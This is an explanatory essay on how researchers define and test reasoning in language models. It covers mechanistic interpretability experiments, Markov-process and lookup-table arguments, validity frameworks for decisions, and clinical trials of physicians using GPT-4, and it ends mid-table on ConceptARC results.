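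### What the definition lets in

The definition is very permissive about which rules a system uses and how it picks them. Lawrence and Maasch say that the process would still be valid if a selector chose rules at random, chose them adversarially, or always chose the rule that changes nothing. A system that kept restating that Ann is taller than Cy would reason validly even though it would never answer the question.

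A student who derives one pointless consequence after another from a set of axioms makes no logical mistake, and a proof-checking program would accept every line. Because Lawrence and Maasch separate validity from good choices, they can also say that two people with conflicting moral principles both reason validly. But their definition of reasoning excludes most of what people admire in a good reasoner, such as knowing which step will help. They acknowledge that the system may use intelligence or creativity to select a rule.

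Nwadike and colleagues instead define reasoning as search, which makes the selection of steps central. They trace this definition to John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to look for other ideas that connect them. Lawrence and Maasch reply with a remark by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that the same theorem-proving program can count as search if one considers how it finds a path to the theorem, or as reasoning if one considers whether each new line follows from earlier ones. Here the two definitions seem to describe different parts of one activity, though a system that selected steps at random would satisfy only Lawrence and Maasch's.

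A more serious problem is that the definition is too permissive about rules. The program that always returns the first name in the puzzle applies one rule exactly, so its transitions are valid, though unsound when the first person isn't the tallest. Ned Block's giant lookup table also qualifies, because it exactly applies the rule "find the question and return the stored answer", yet a mechanistic definition was supposed to exclude such a table.

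Language models meet the definition in the same way. In their appendix, Lawrence and Maasch work through a simple next-token predictor that looks only at the previous word. Suppose "taller" occurs 100 times in its training text and "than" follows it 80 times. After "taller", the predictor gives "than" a probability of 80/100, and it prints the most probable word. The rules are the formulas for counting and choosing, the evidence is the prompt, and each printed word is a new belief. The process is valid even if the resulting text is false. Lawrence and Maasch describe large language models as a more complex case of next-token prediction. A large language model also computes its probabilities by fixed arithmetic, so it seems to satisfy the definition however badly it does on ordering puzzles.

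They recognise that fitting the definition may mean very little. Their checklist for researchers requires a useful and nontrivial reasoning process beyond a model's standard operation, and what counts as useful depends on the setting. They don't define "nontrivial", so this requirement doesn't quite solve the problem.

The definition's requirement that researchers name the rules helps more. "This model reasons" is incomplete until they replace it with a claim that could be false, such as "this model works out order by applying transitivity to the stated comparisons". The choice of rules matters because a network can compute its next token exactly while handling comparisons of height only roughly. Researchers also have to name the rules before looking at the errors. The definition allows rules that involve chance, so someone could otherwise describe a model that gets transitivity wrong 2%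 of the time as exactly following the rule "apply transitivity with probability 0.98".

A looser definition could relax the demand for exactness and say that a system reasons about order if it normally reaches its answers by forming and using intermediate results about who is taller than whom. This would allow for slips but exclude both the lookup table and the first-name program, because neither forms intermediate results. Most of the experimental evidence bears on this version.

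### How researchers look for intermediate steps

To support a claim of this kind, a researcher first needs a hypothesis about the intermediate steps, for example that the model represents "Ann is taller than Cy" before it answers. The researcher then has to locate that representation in the network and test its role by intervening on it. The same mechanism should also appear in other tasks that require the same step, since otherwise it may be peculiar to one puzzle.

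Probing tests whether a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token, contain particular information. A researcher collects activations from thousands of puzzles and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict from them whether the first person in each puzzle is taller than the third. If the probe is accurate on new puzzles, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, though, so researchers need further tests to find out whether it does.

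Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on the original puzzle, and then on one in which Bob is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Cy, and stores the activations from the second run. The model then processes the original puzzle again, but this time the researcher overwrites the activations at one place with the stored ones. If the answer shifts towards "Bob", that place carries information that the model uses to answer. A common measure of the shift is

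$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability of "Bob" in the run named. If that probability is 0.05 in the original run, 0.90 in the run on the other puzzle and 0.73 after patching, the result is 0.68/0.85, or 0.8. Patching one place has then produced 80% of the full change. By repeating this at every place, the researcher gets a map of the parts that matter.

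Patching shows where information matters but doesn't always show what that information is, since a single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things. Circuit tracing tries to solve this by training a second network to imitate the computations inside the first, using units of which only a few are active at a time. These units, called features, are easier to interpret. For example, one might be active mainly when the text is about Texas. The researcher then calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draws the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the second network, the researcher still has to test it by altering the corresponding activations in the original.

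### Recalling facts, doing sums and finding paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have linked Dallas directly to Austin, or it could have identified the state first. The resulting graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used activity for British Columbia, it answered "Victoria".

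This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate result. If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, swapping them would not have produced the capital of the new state or province. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with something more like a memorised association. A strict mechanistic definition would have trouble classifying that mixture, while the looser version could count it as reasoning if the two-step route contributes much to the answer.

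In the same work, one mechanism recurs across tasks. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. Features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in different kinds of text, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in the model, but not how common they are.

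Arithmetic in other models looks even less like the procedure taught at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied several openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that affected its answers, then examined individual neurons. Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern and raised the probability of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the probability of results between 150 and 180, and another that of results ending in 8. Together they would most strongly promote 158, 168 and 178, and further neurons would have to narrow the choice to 158. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem reduced accuracy more than switching off other neurons.

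Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It isn't a lookup table, because the same neurons contribute to many sums, nor is it the subtraction algorithm, so Lawrence and Maasch could not count it as exact application of the rule of subtraction. It is also unclear whether it meets the looser definition, because the neurons mostly contribute to the answer in parallel, whereas the steps of the ordering puzzle depend on each other. Someone who thinks that reasoning needs a chain of intermediate results should probably say that the model calculates without reasoning, at least on such short problems.

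Brinkmann and colleagues found a clearer chain in a much simpler system. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), they trained a six-layer network to find paths through trees, which are diagrams whose branches never rejoin. The network received a list of the connections in a tree of 16 points, a starting point and a goal, and had to print the path between them. It got 99.7% of new trees right. Probes and interventions indicated that it worked backwards from the goal, climbing about one connection per layer. For longer paths, it worked out several pieces in parallel and joined them.

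Finding a path through a tree is similar to the ordering puzzle with more names, and here the researchers could describe an algorithm whose later steps depend on earlier ones. By the looser definition, the network reasons about paths. The result shows that training on next-token prediction can produce such a mechanism, but this network is tiny and learned nothing else, and a much larger model trained on internet text may solve the same problem differently. None of these experiments examined a reasoning model writing thousands of tokens, and researchers disagree about how much any intervention can prove.

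### Markov processes and next-token prediction

Højer argues that a language model does not reason, because it is a Markov process. In a Markov process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, not on how the process got there. A language model fits this description if one treats the last $L$ tokens, the most it can take in, as its state.

Højer then considers training, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match a body of text. Nothing in that objective enforces logic. When a model gives the same answer to two logically equivalent puzzles, he attributes this to regularities in the data and sees no guarantee that it will happen again. Because definitions of reasoning typically require a logical and systematic process, he concludes that language models don't meet them. He proposes calling what the models do "inference", in the statistical sense of predicting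 from data.

The Markov description can't support this conclusion by itself, because it fits every finite computer. A computer with fixed memory has finitely many possible states. Once its input is loaded, its present state determines the next one, so it is a Markov process whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. That includes a computer running a theorem prover, which applies rules of logic if any machine does. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly allow reasoning processes to be Markovian if the present state contains all the information required for the next step. They also show how a Turing machine fits their definition.

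People often call Markov processes "memoryless", which makes the argument look stronger than it is. A language model's state includes the whole puzzle and any partial results it has written down, as long as they fit within $L$ tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for only 1,000 of them has $100{,}000^{1000}$, or $10^{5000}$, possible full inputs. Training text could cover only a minute fraction of these, so the model must have some way of assigning probabilities to the rest. Calling the model a Markov process doesn't settle whether it does this by anything like reasoning.

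Højer's point about training is stronger. The designer of a theorem prover can show that every step it takes follows from its rules, and nobody can show this for a language model. But a model could still reason without that guarantee, as a person who learned logic from examples does. Højer contrasts regularities learned from data with logical mechanisms, yet a network might match the data by acquiring a logical mechanism. The small path-finding network seems to have done so, since it learned to work backwards from its goal while being trained only to predict the next token. Højer plans to train small networks on artificial data whose logical structure he controls, which is a good way to find out when this happens.

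People often make a shorter version of his argument, that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same logic people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing. The comparison illustrates that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, though they accept that it is imperfect, since people may have evolved in a richer environment than text from the internet. They also point out that prediction is no longer the only objective, since most models are now trained further.

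This reply removes an objection to the claim that models reason but gives little support to the claim. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no positive argument that language models think. Anyone who says that models "just" predict has to name the capacity that prediction can't produce. If someone else then credits a model with that capacity, they still have to find it in the model.

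### How human-like the process must be

Researchers who look for a reasoning process have to decide how closely it must resemble the human one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of resemblance, building on work by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They have "hard" equivalence, which was Pylyshyn's own standard, if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think this standard is too strict for a machine, since a network trained on text is unlikely to work like a brain and doesn't need to.

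Richardson and colleagues propose an intermediate standard, which they call strong equivalence. It requires two systems to share seven features of process, though each can realise them in its own way. The features include trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty, returning to a problem over time and being answerable to others. This may be a reasonable standard for scientific or artistic work, and they are writing about intelligence in general, but it fits reasoning less well. Someone who reads the two comparisons and immediately concludes that Ann is the tallest has tried only once and revised nothing, but has surely reasoned.

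How closely a model's mechanism resembles the human one matters more when the claim is about human minds. Centaur is a language model trained further on more than ten million choices by participants in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a model trained to reproduce people's choices will naturally do so, whatever its internal mechanism. They call the inference from human-level performance to a human-like mechanism the "ascription fallacy". To test this inference, they gave a description of a standard decision task to other language models that had no special training. These models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

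Da Pelo and colleagues also accept a partial match. They describe a continuum from models that share only a person's outputs to models that share more and more of the person's structure, the far end of which would be a copy of the person. A researcher has to choose a level of description and justify the choice. For the ordering puzzle, that level might include the comparisons and the order in which the system combines them, but not the chemistry of neurons.

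Hussain and colleagues accept that restricting the word "reasoning" to human processes is logically coherent, but they consider it unproductive. They say that animal researchers learned a great deal by extending words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" beyond people.

Reasoning like a human can even conflict with applying rules exactly. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one puzzle, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros, but nobody mows it. The question is whether Paul got the money. In formal logic, Mary's statement leaves this open, because Paul could have been paid for something else. People tend to say no, because they take her to mean that he will be paid only if he mows. Some models followed the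 logical meaning of "if" perfectly and missed this implication, while others applied a single interpretation to every sentence.

Morosi and colleagues describe this as accurate rule-based processing but not human-like reasoning. They recorded only answers, so they can't show that any model applied a rule internally. If one did, Lawrence and Maasch would have to count that as reasoning, even though the model misunderstood Mary. The people who said no may also have been following rules, including one about what speakers normally mean when they make an offer.

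## Reasoning defined by use in a decision

A use-based definition ties the word "reasoning" to whether someone making a decision is justified in treating the model as a reasoner. For example, a physician might have to decide whether to trust a language model to draft lists of possible diagnoses. Her decision depends partly on what she will do with the lists and how much harm a mistake would cause, so neither a full record of the model's past answers nor a full map of its circuits would settle it.

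Two views lead people to this definition. Pragmatists think it makes sense to call a system a reasoner when treating it as one helps people predict its behaviour well enough for their purpose. People who take a relational view think the ability to reason belongs to a model together with its users, task and setting.

### Treating a system as a reasoner to predict it

When someone runs towards a bus stop, onlookers assume that the person wants to catch the bus. They can then predict, without knowing anything about nerves or muscles, that the person will wave at the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Taking it means treating a thing as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act on them.

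In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues use the bus stop example and extend the argument to language models. They point out, as Turing did, that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mental states. People attribute such states to each other because a few beliefs and desires are much easier to handle than the underlying biology, and still give good predictions. Van Dijk and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Richard Rorty's idea that these concepts need no justification beyond helping a community achieve its goals.

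They write about understanding and intentionality, but the argument extends easily to reasoning. Suppose a user adds to the puzzle about Ann, Bob and Cy that Dee is taller than Ann. The user can immediately predict the answer "Dee" by assuming that the model will draw the obvious conclusion, which no user could do by working through billions of parameters. According to van Dijk and colleagues, thinking about what a model "knows" or "confuses" also helps people phrase requests briefly and explain errors to each other. They don't recommend this approach for every complex machine, since engineers who want to land a rover on Mars do better with physics.

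Under the pragmatic view, unlike a behavioural definition, whether a model counts as reasoning depends on what the person predicting its behaviour wants. Scientists usually want not only a good prediction of the next answer but also an explanation that is simple, covers many cases and fits other accepted theories. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that talk of mental states in language models may not fit well with research that maps such states to brain activity. A helpdesk manager could therefore have good reason to treat a model as a reasoner when a neuroscientist studying the same model does not.

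The view also limits which systems count as reasoners, because a pragmatist will compare that description with others. Suppose the program that always returns the first name in an ordering puzzle is tested on 100 puzzles, and that name is right in 90 of them. Someone who assumes that the program reasons correctly will predict 90 of its outputs, while someone who assumes that it returns the first name will predict all 100 with less effort. A pragmatist who knows both descriptions therefore gains nothing by calling the program a reasoner. But a user who has only seen puzzles with the tallest person first would find the two descriptions equally good, and might be badly surprised when a puzzle lists someone else first.

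### The model together with its users

*Machine understanding* gives the most developed version of the relational view for AI, although its subject is understanding. It separates four things that people may mean by "the system":

- a base system, such as language models as a class
- a trained system, such as one particular version of GPT-4
- an embedded system, which is a trained model with access to tools, a database or a person's instructions
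- a distributed system, in which the model and, for instance, the person prompting it form one unit.

In a distributed system, understanding need not be in any one part. People already talk about groups this way when they ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness. Similarly, a physician and a model might together reach a diagnosis that neither would have reached alone.

This view suits how organisations use models, since few act on the raw output of a base model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a law firm that wants memos on employment law. The firm's clients see only the memo after a lawyer's review. That memo, the base model, the same model connected to a legal database and the finished application are four different objects, and a test result for one doesn't automatically apply to another.

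Another version of the relational view treats reasoning as a social practice, which philosophers such as Robert Brandom describe as giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts that Ann is the tallest commits to defending the claim if challenged, or else withdrawing it. Richardson and colleagues similarly list being answerable to others among their features of intelligence. A model can print a defence or a retraction of its diagnosis, but the physician who signs the patient's record has to answer for the diagnosis. This version therefore also suggests treating the physician and the model as one unit.

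Crediting the whole unit is a problem because one part may be responsible for the entire result. If the physician ignores the model and gets the diagnosis right, the unit also gets it right, but that isn't a good reason to buy the model. Measuring the model's contribution requires comparing physicians who have it with physicians who don't.

### From a score to a decision

Both views need a way to judge when treating a system as a reasoner is sufficiently justified, and the theory of educational and psychological testing provides one. In 1989, Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. By including actions, he made the consequences of using a test relevant to whether it is valid.

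Messick's definition didn't tell researchers which evidence to collect. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed that they write out, as an argument, every step from the score to the conclusion or decision, along with what each step assumes. They would then gather evidence on those assumptions, starting with the most doubtful. Kane (2013) set out the approach more fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, where he held that more ambitious claims need more support.

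Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They write the basic pattern as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I ,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $A$ stands for the additional assumptions, and $I$ is the inference that someone wants to draw. A researcher states the inference, lists the assumptions that would make it valid, looks for evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, a well-known test of image classification, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores support claims about which models are better than others, but not claims about how often a model will be wrong on other images. A hospital could use a ranking of that kind to choose between two models, but the ranking wouldn't tell it whether to use either.

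Suppose someone claims that a model reasons well enough to draft a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The scoring step below follows *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, an educators' guide to Kane's framework, and the remaining steps adapt those of Freiesleben and Zezulka.

| Step | What it claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
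| Scoring | The model's list for a written case deserves the score it got | The scoring guide rewards good lists, and graders apply it consistently |
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other written cases of this kind | The cases are a fair sample, are numerous enough and were not in the training text |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well with real patients' records | Real records contain the information that the author of a written case chose to include |
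| Interpretation | The score reflects diagnostic reasoning | There is a sound theory of diagnostic reasoning, and the score behaves as the theory predicts |
| Decision | Physicians should work from the model's drafts | The benefits outweigh the costs, the policy is fair to different groups of patients, and it has no harmful side effects, such as physicians losing skills |

Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that interpreting a score is separate from using it. Even if a score reflects diagnostic reasoning, physicians may have good reasons not to use the model. If they decide against it because it is slow, that doesn't count against the interpretation.

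Each step may have good evidence behind it without the evidence as a whole supporting the decision. Kane wrote in 2013 that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds replies that this assumes the links form a chain. Different people usually carry out the studies, and one study's conclusion may not be the next study's starting point. Reynolds cites vendors of legal research tools who advertised their products as free of invented citations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. In a 2025 journal article, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from two of the vendors and found hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on more than 17% of queries.

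The steps can even join up properly and still give the wrong answer. In 100 cases, suppose that model A's drafts contain 10 errors and model B's contain 30. Physicians reviewing all the drafts catch 30 of the 40 errors, or 75%. Someone who combines these two findings will predict that 2.5 of A's errors and 7.5 of B's will remain after review. But A's errors might be subtle and B's crude, so that the physicians catch only 3 of A's and 27 of B's. Then 7 of A's errors remain, against 3 of B's, and the model with the better drafts produces the worse final diagnoses. The calculation needs the chance that physicians miss an error made by that particular model:

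$$P(\text{error remains}) = P(\text{error in draft}) \times P(\text{physician misses it} \mid \text{error in draft, model}) .$$

Reynolds describes a similar case with legal memos, in which the higher-scoring systems mostly omit an important precedent while the lower-scoring ones invent citations that any reviewer would notice.

### When to act on an answer

For a decision to be justified, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the rule behind it must reflect what the possible outcomes are worth. In the simplest case, a user either acts on the system's answer or does nothing. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting on a right answer and $c$ the cost of acting on a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, which is more than zero only if

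$$p > \frac{c}{b+c} .$$

Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time. A medical student uses it to quiz herself, and a wrong answer wastes about as much of her time as a right one saves. Here $b = c$, so the threshold is 50%, and she gains $0.8b$ per question on average. A clinic wants to start a risky treatment based on the same model's answers, and a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. This raises the threshold to 95%, so the accuracy that was enough for the student is too low for the clinic, which would lose $1.9b - 0.9b = b$ per patient on average.

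The threshold also depends on the alternative to using the model. If the clinic has to treat every patient, and its physicians choose correctly 85% of the time, the model only has to be right more often than they are. A right choice is equally good whoever makes it, and a wrong one equally bad, so $b$ and $c$ don't affect the comparison, and the model's 90% is better than the physicians' 85%.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which answers are reliable. The model might be right in 97.5% of common cases but only 60% of rare ones. If 80% of cases are common, its overall accuracy is 90%. A clinic that requires 95% accuracy could then use the model for common cases only, provided the clinic can identify those cases in advance.

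Most proposals for medical use have a physician check the answers, which changes the sum again. Say that she accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and catches a share $r$ of the wrong ones, and that she does nothing when she rejects an answer. The average value, before counting her time, is

$$spb - (1-r)(1-p)c .$$

With 90% accuracy, $c = 19b$ and $s = 0.9$, this is positive if she catches more than about 57% of the wrong answers. If she catches 80%, the model that was unacceptable on its own yields an average gain of $0.43b$. If she catches only half, it yields a loss. Measuring $r$ and $s$ requires a trial in which people work with the model, because benchmarks don't measure how people respond to it.

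### Trials of physicians working with a model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were attending physicians and 24 were residents, and each had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

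The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. In a secondary analysis, GPT-4 working alone on the same cases had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians with only their usual resources, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

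These results suggest that physicians don't always take good advice when they get it. The physicians in the trial would probably have scored much higher if they had handed in GPT-4's answers unchanged. Goh and colleagues suggested that they may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

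Someone with a behavioural definition could fairly conclude that GPT-4 did at least as well as the physicians at the diagnostic reasoning in these cases. On a use-based definition, the trial provides little support for treating GPT-4 as a reasoner when physicians can consult it however they like. It also doesn't establish that GPT-4 should work alone. The 92% is a median score on a grading scale that also rewards supporting evidence and next steps, not the probability that the diagnosis is right, so it isn't directly comparable with a 95% threshold. The physicians also worked on written cases, not with patients, so the extrapolation step remains untested.

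In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about patient management, which often have no clear right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored roughly six percentage points higher than those without it. GPT-4 could have helped equally with diagnosis, because a six-point benefit lies within the diagnostic trial's interval of −4 to 8. The management trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so it provides no more evidence about recent models than the diagnostic trial does.

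The 2025 trial *From Tool to Teammate* responded directly to the finding that physicians with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone. It randomised participants to test ways of working with a version of GPT-4 customised with instructions to collaborate on diagnosis. This fits the relational view well, because the trial tests a model together with a procedure for using it. A good result would support that combination but wouldn't necessarily apply to physicians who use an ordinary chat window.

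*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that randomised evidence on open-ended diagnosis remains scarce, and still treats the 2024 trial as the most rigorous test it found. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones may give better advice, but that may not be enough, since the physicians in the diagnostic trial already had access to a model that outscored them.

The most useful evidence for a decision about a particular workplace is a trial in that workplace. Reynolds outlines one for an employment-law group in Ontario that wants a model to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. The group would fix the whole configuration in advance, including the model, the database and the instructions for the lawyers who review each memo. It would then score the same memos before and after review, report results for the two kinds of question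 separately, and test the system on cases that nobody had used to develop it. Reynolds calls such a study a replacement for the benchmark, because the group can decide from the results without first showing that the base model is good at legal reasoning in general.

### Whether this still defines reasoning

Critics can object that, under a use-based definition, the same model can count as a reasoner for one user and not for another. When a clinic uses the medical student's model, the threshold rises from 50% to 95% and the model no longer counts as a reasoner. People judge each other's reasoning differently. A junior doctor who works out nine doses in ten correctly can reason about doses, and a hospital can accept this and still not let her prescribe alone.

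In the theory of testing, this dependence on use is intentional. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) write in *The argument-based approach to validity* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a health questionnaire's score within a context of use, not to the questionnaire itself. Defenders of a use-based definition can add that many ordinary descriptions also depend on circumstances. Whether a ladder is long enough, for example, depends on the wall.

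But a ladder's length explains both verdicts, and a critic can say that reasoning is more like the length. Van Dijk and colleagues would answer that nobody can observe this supposed further fact, in people or in machines. That answer is less convincing for language models than for people, because researchers can alter a model's internal states at will, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they made a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research, which they see as being at a different level of explanation.

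A system can also be reliable without reasoning. A thermometer, for example, is accurate enough for most decisions about what to wear. Neither the threshold for acting on an answer nor a successful trial is enough to exclude it, so a use-based definition also needs the pragmatists' condition that people predict the system better by treating it as a reasoner than by describing it in some simpler way.

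Freiesleben, who prefers to define reasoning by a network of related constructs, objects that Messick and Kane offer too little theory of the construct being measured. They ask whether people may draw a particular inference from a score, but say comparatively little about what the score measures. He also repeats a complaint by Borsboom and others that validity becomes too broad when it includes the ethical and practical consequences of a test. He still accepts Kane's approach for some purposes, as his work with Zezulka suggests, but thinks it suits narrower constructs, such as weather forecasting performance, better than reasoning.

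Kane replies that the evidence should match the claim. As Freiesleben notes, Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network behind them. A hospital that claims only that its physicians miss fewer diagnoses when they use a certain model can support this with a trial and needs no theory of reasoning. If it also claims that the model reasons about diagnoses, it needs evidence for the interpretation step in the table, which the trial doesn't provide. Reynolds takes the same position, declining to define "reasoning" and arguing that an evaluator can check the steps towards a decision whether the claim about reasoning is supported, rejected or left out.

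This reply defends the decision but makes the word "reasoning" look unnecessary. If the hospital can decide equally well without the word, then it has learned from its trial when to rely on the model, but not whether the model reasons. A pragmatist can still argue that the word is useful if physicians work better with the model when they think of it as a reasoner. Researchers could test that by giving two groups of physicians the same model, describing it to one group as a colleague who reasons and to the other as a search tool, and comparing their diagnoses.

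## Whether right answers show a reasoning process

If a model solves 90 of 100 ordering puzzles, people who define reasoning by behaviour question only whether it would succeed on a wide enough range of problems. People who define it by mechanism also ask which process produced the answers. Ned Block tried to show that the process matters by imagining a giant lookup table that always answers well but plainly doesn't think.

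### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against a refined version of Turing's test, which counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a conversation limited to, say, one hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write down every possible conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. Each time the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

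The argument has three premises:

1. On the behavioural definition, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to every input is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The lookup machine isn't intelligent, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

If these are true, the behavioural definition is false, and intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies, a view Block called psychologism. He was writing about intelligence, but the argument applies equally to reasoning, since the machine could answer any ordering puzzle without comparing anyone's height.

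An imaginary counterexample is enough for the second premise, because a definition has to classify every possible system correctly, whether or not anyone could build it. The third premise is easier to doubt because it rests on intuition. Someone who defines reasoning by behaviour can reply that our intuitions about lookup come from small tables, such as phone books, which are useless for anything that isn't in them. But they then have to accept the implausible conclusion that a machine can reason when all it ever does is find a matching entry.

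Even if the argument is sound, it only shows that reasoning does not consist in giving right answers. Right answers could still be very good evidence of a reasoning process, depending on how likely it is that a real system looked them up.

### How much a table would have to hold

A language with only 20 words has $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, strings of 20 words. To store them all, a network with a trillion parameters would have to fit $10^{14}$ strings into each parameter. Most of the strings would be nonsense, but if even one in a billion made sense, there would be 100,000 sensible strings for each parameter.

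Ordering puzzles are also too numerous to store. Take five people from a list of 1,000 names, and describe their order with four comparisons between neighbours in height. The comparisons can come in any order, and each can say either "taller" or "shorter". The number of different puzzles is

$$1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996 \times 4! \times 2^4 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{17} .$$

If a researcher draws 100 of these problems at random and a model solves 90, the model can't have done it by storing the answers. A system of feasible size that succeeds this broadly must compute something. This conclusion about mechanism rests entirely on behavioural evidence.

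A single answer can support the same conclusion if nobody knew it before, because the model can't have retrieved a finished solution that nobody had written. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics.

However, we can't tell from the number of puzzles which computation the system performs. In the five-name puzzles, the tallest person is the only one whom no sentence describes as shorter than somebody else. A program of a few lines could cross out everyone on the shorter side of a comparison and print the remaining name. It would solve all $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ puzzles without combining two comparisons or working out the whole order. Anyone who inferred from its perfect score that it had worked out the order could discover the mistake by asking whether the second person is taller than the fourth,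 which the program can't answer.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a different working hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models may perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Such a model would put together an answer from many similar examples in its training data, so it wouldn't need to have stored that particular answer. The reply from size doesn't count against this hypothesis, which is about mechanism. To test it, researchers need cases in which retrieval and reasoning would produce different results.

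### Right answers from unintended rules

In 1904, many experts believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out the right answers with his hoof. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Pfungst established this from behaviour alone, by choosing conditions in which arithmetic and face-reading would give different results.

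Mitchell's group looked for something similar in reasoning models, using 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

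The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main version, each model received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, and had to return the new grid and state the rule in words. Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. For comparison, they also sorted rules written by people who had seen the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study.

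The results below are for models with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
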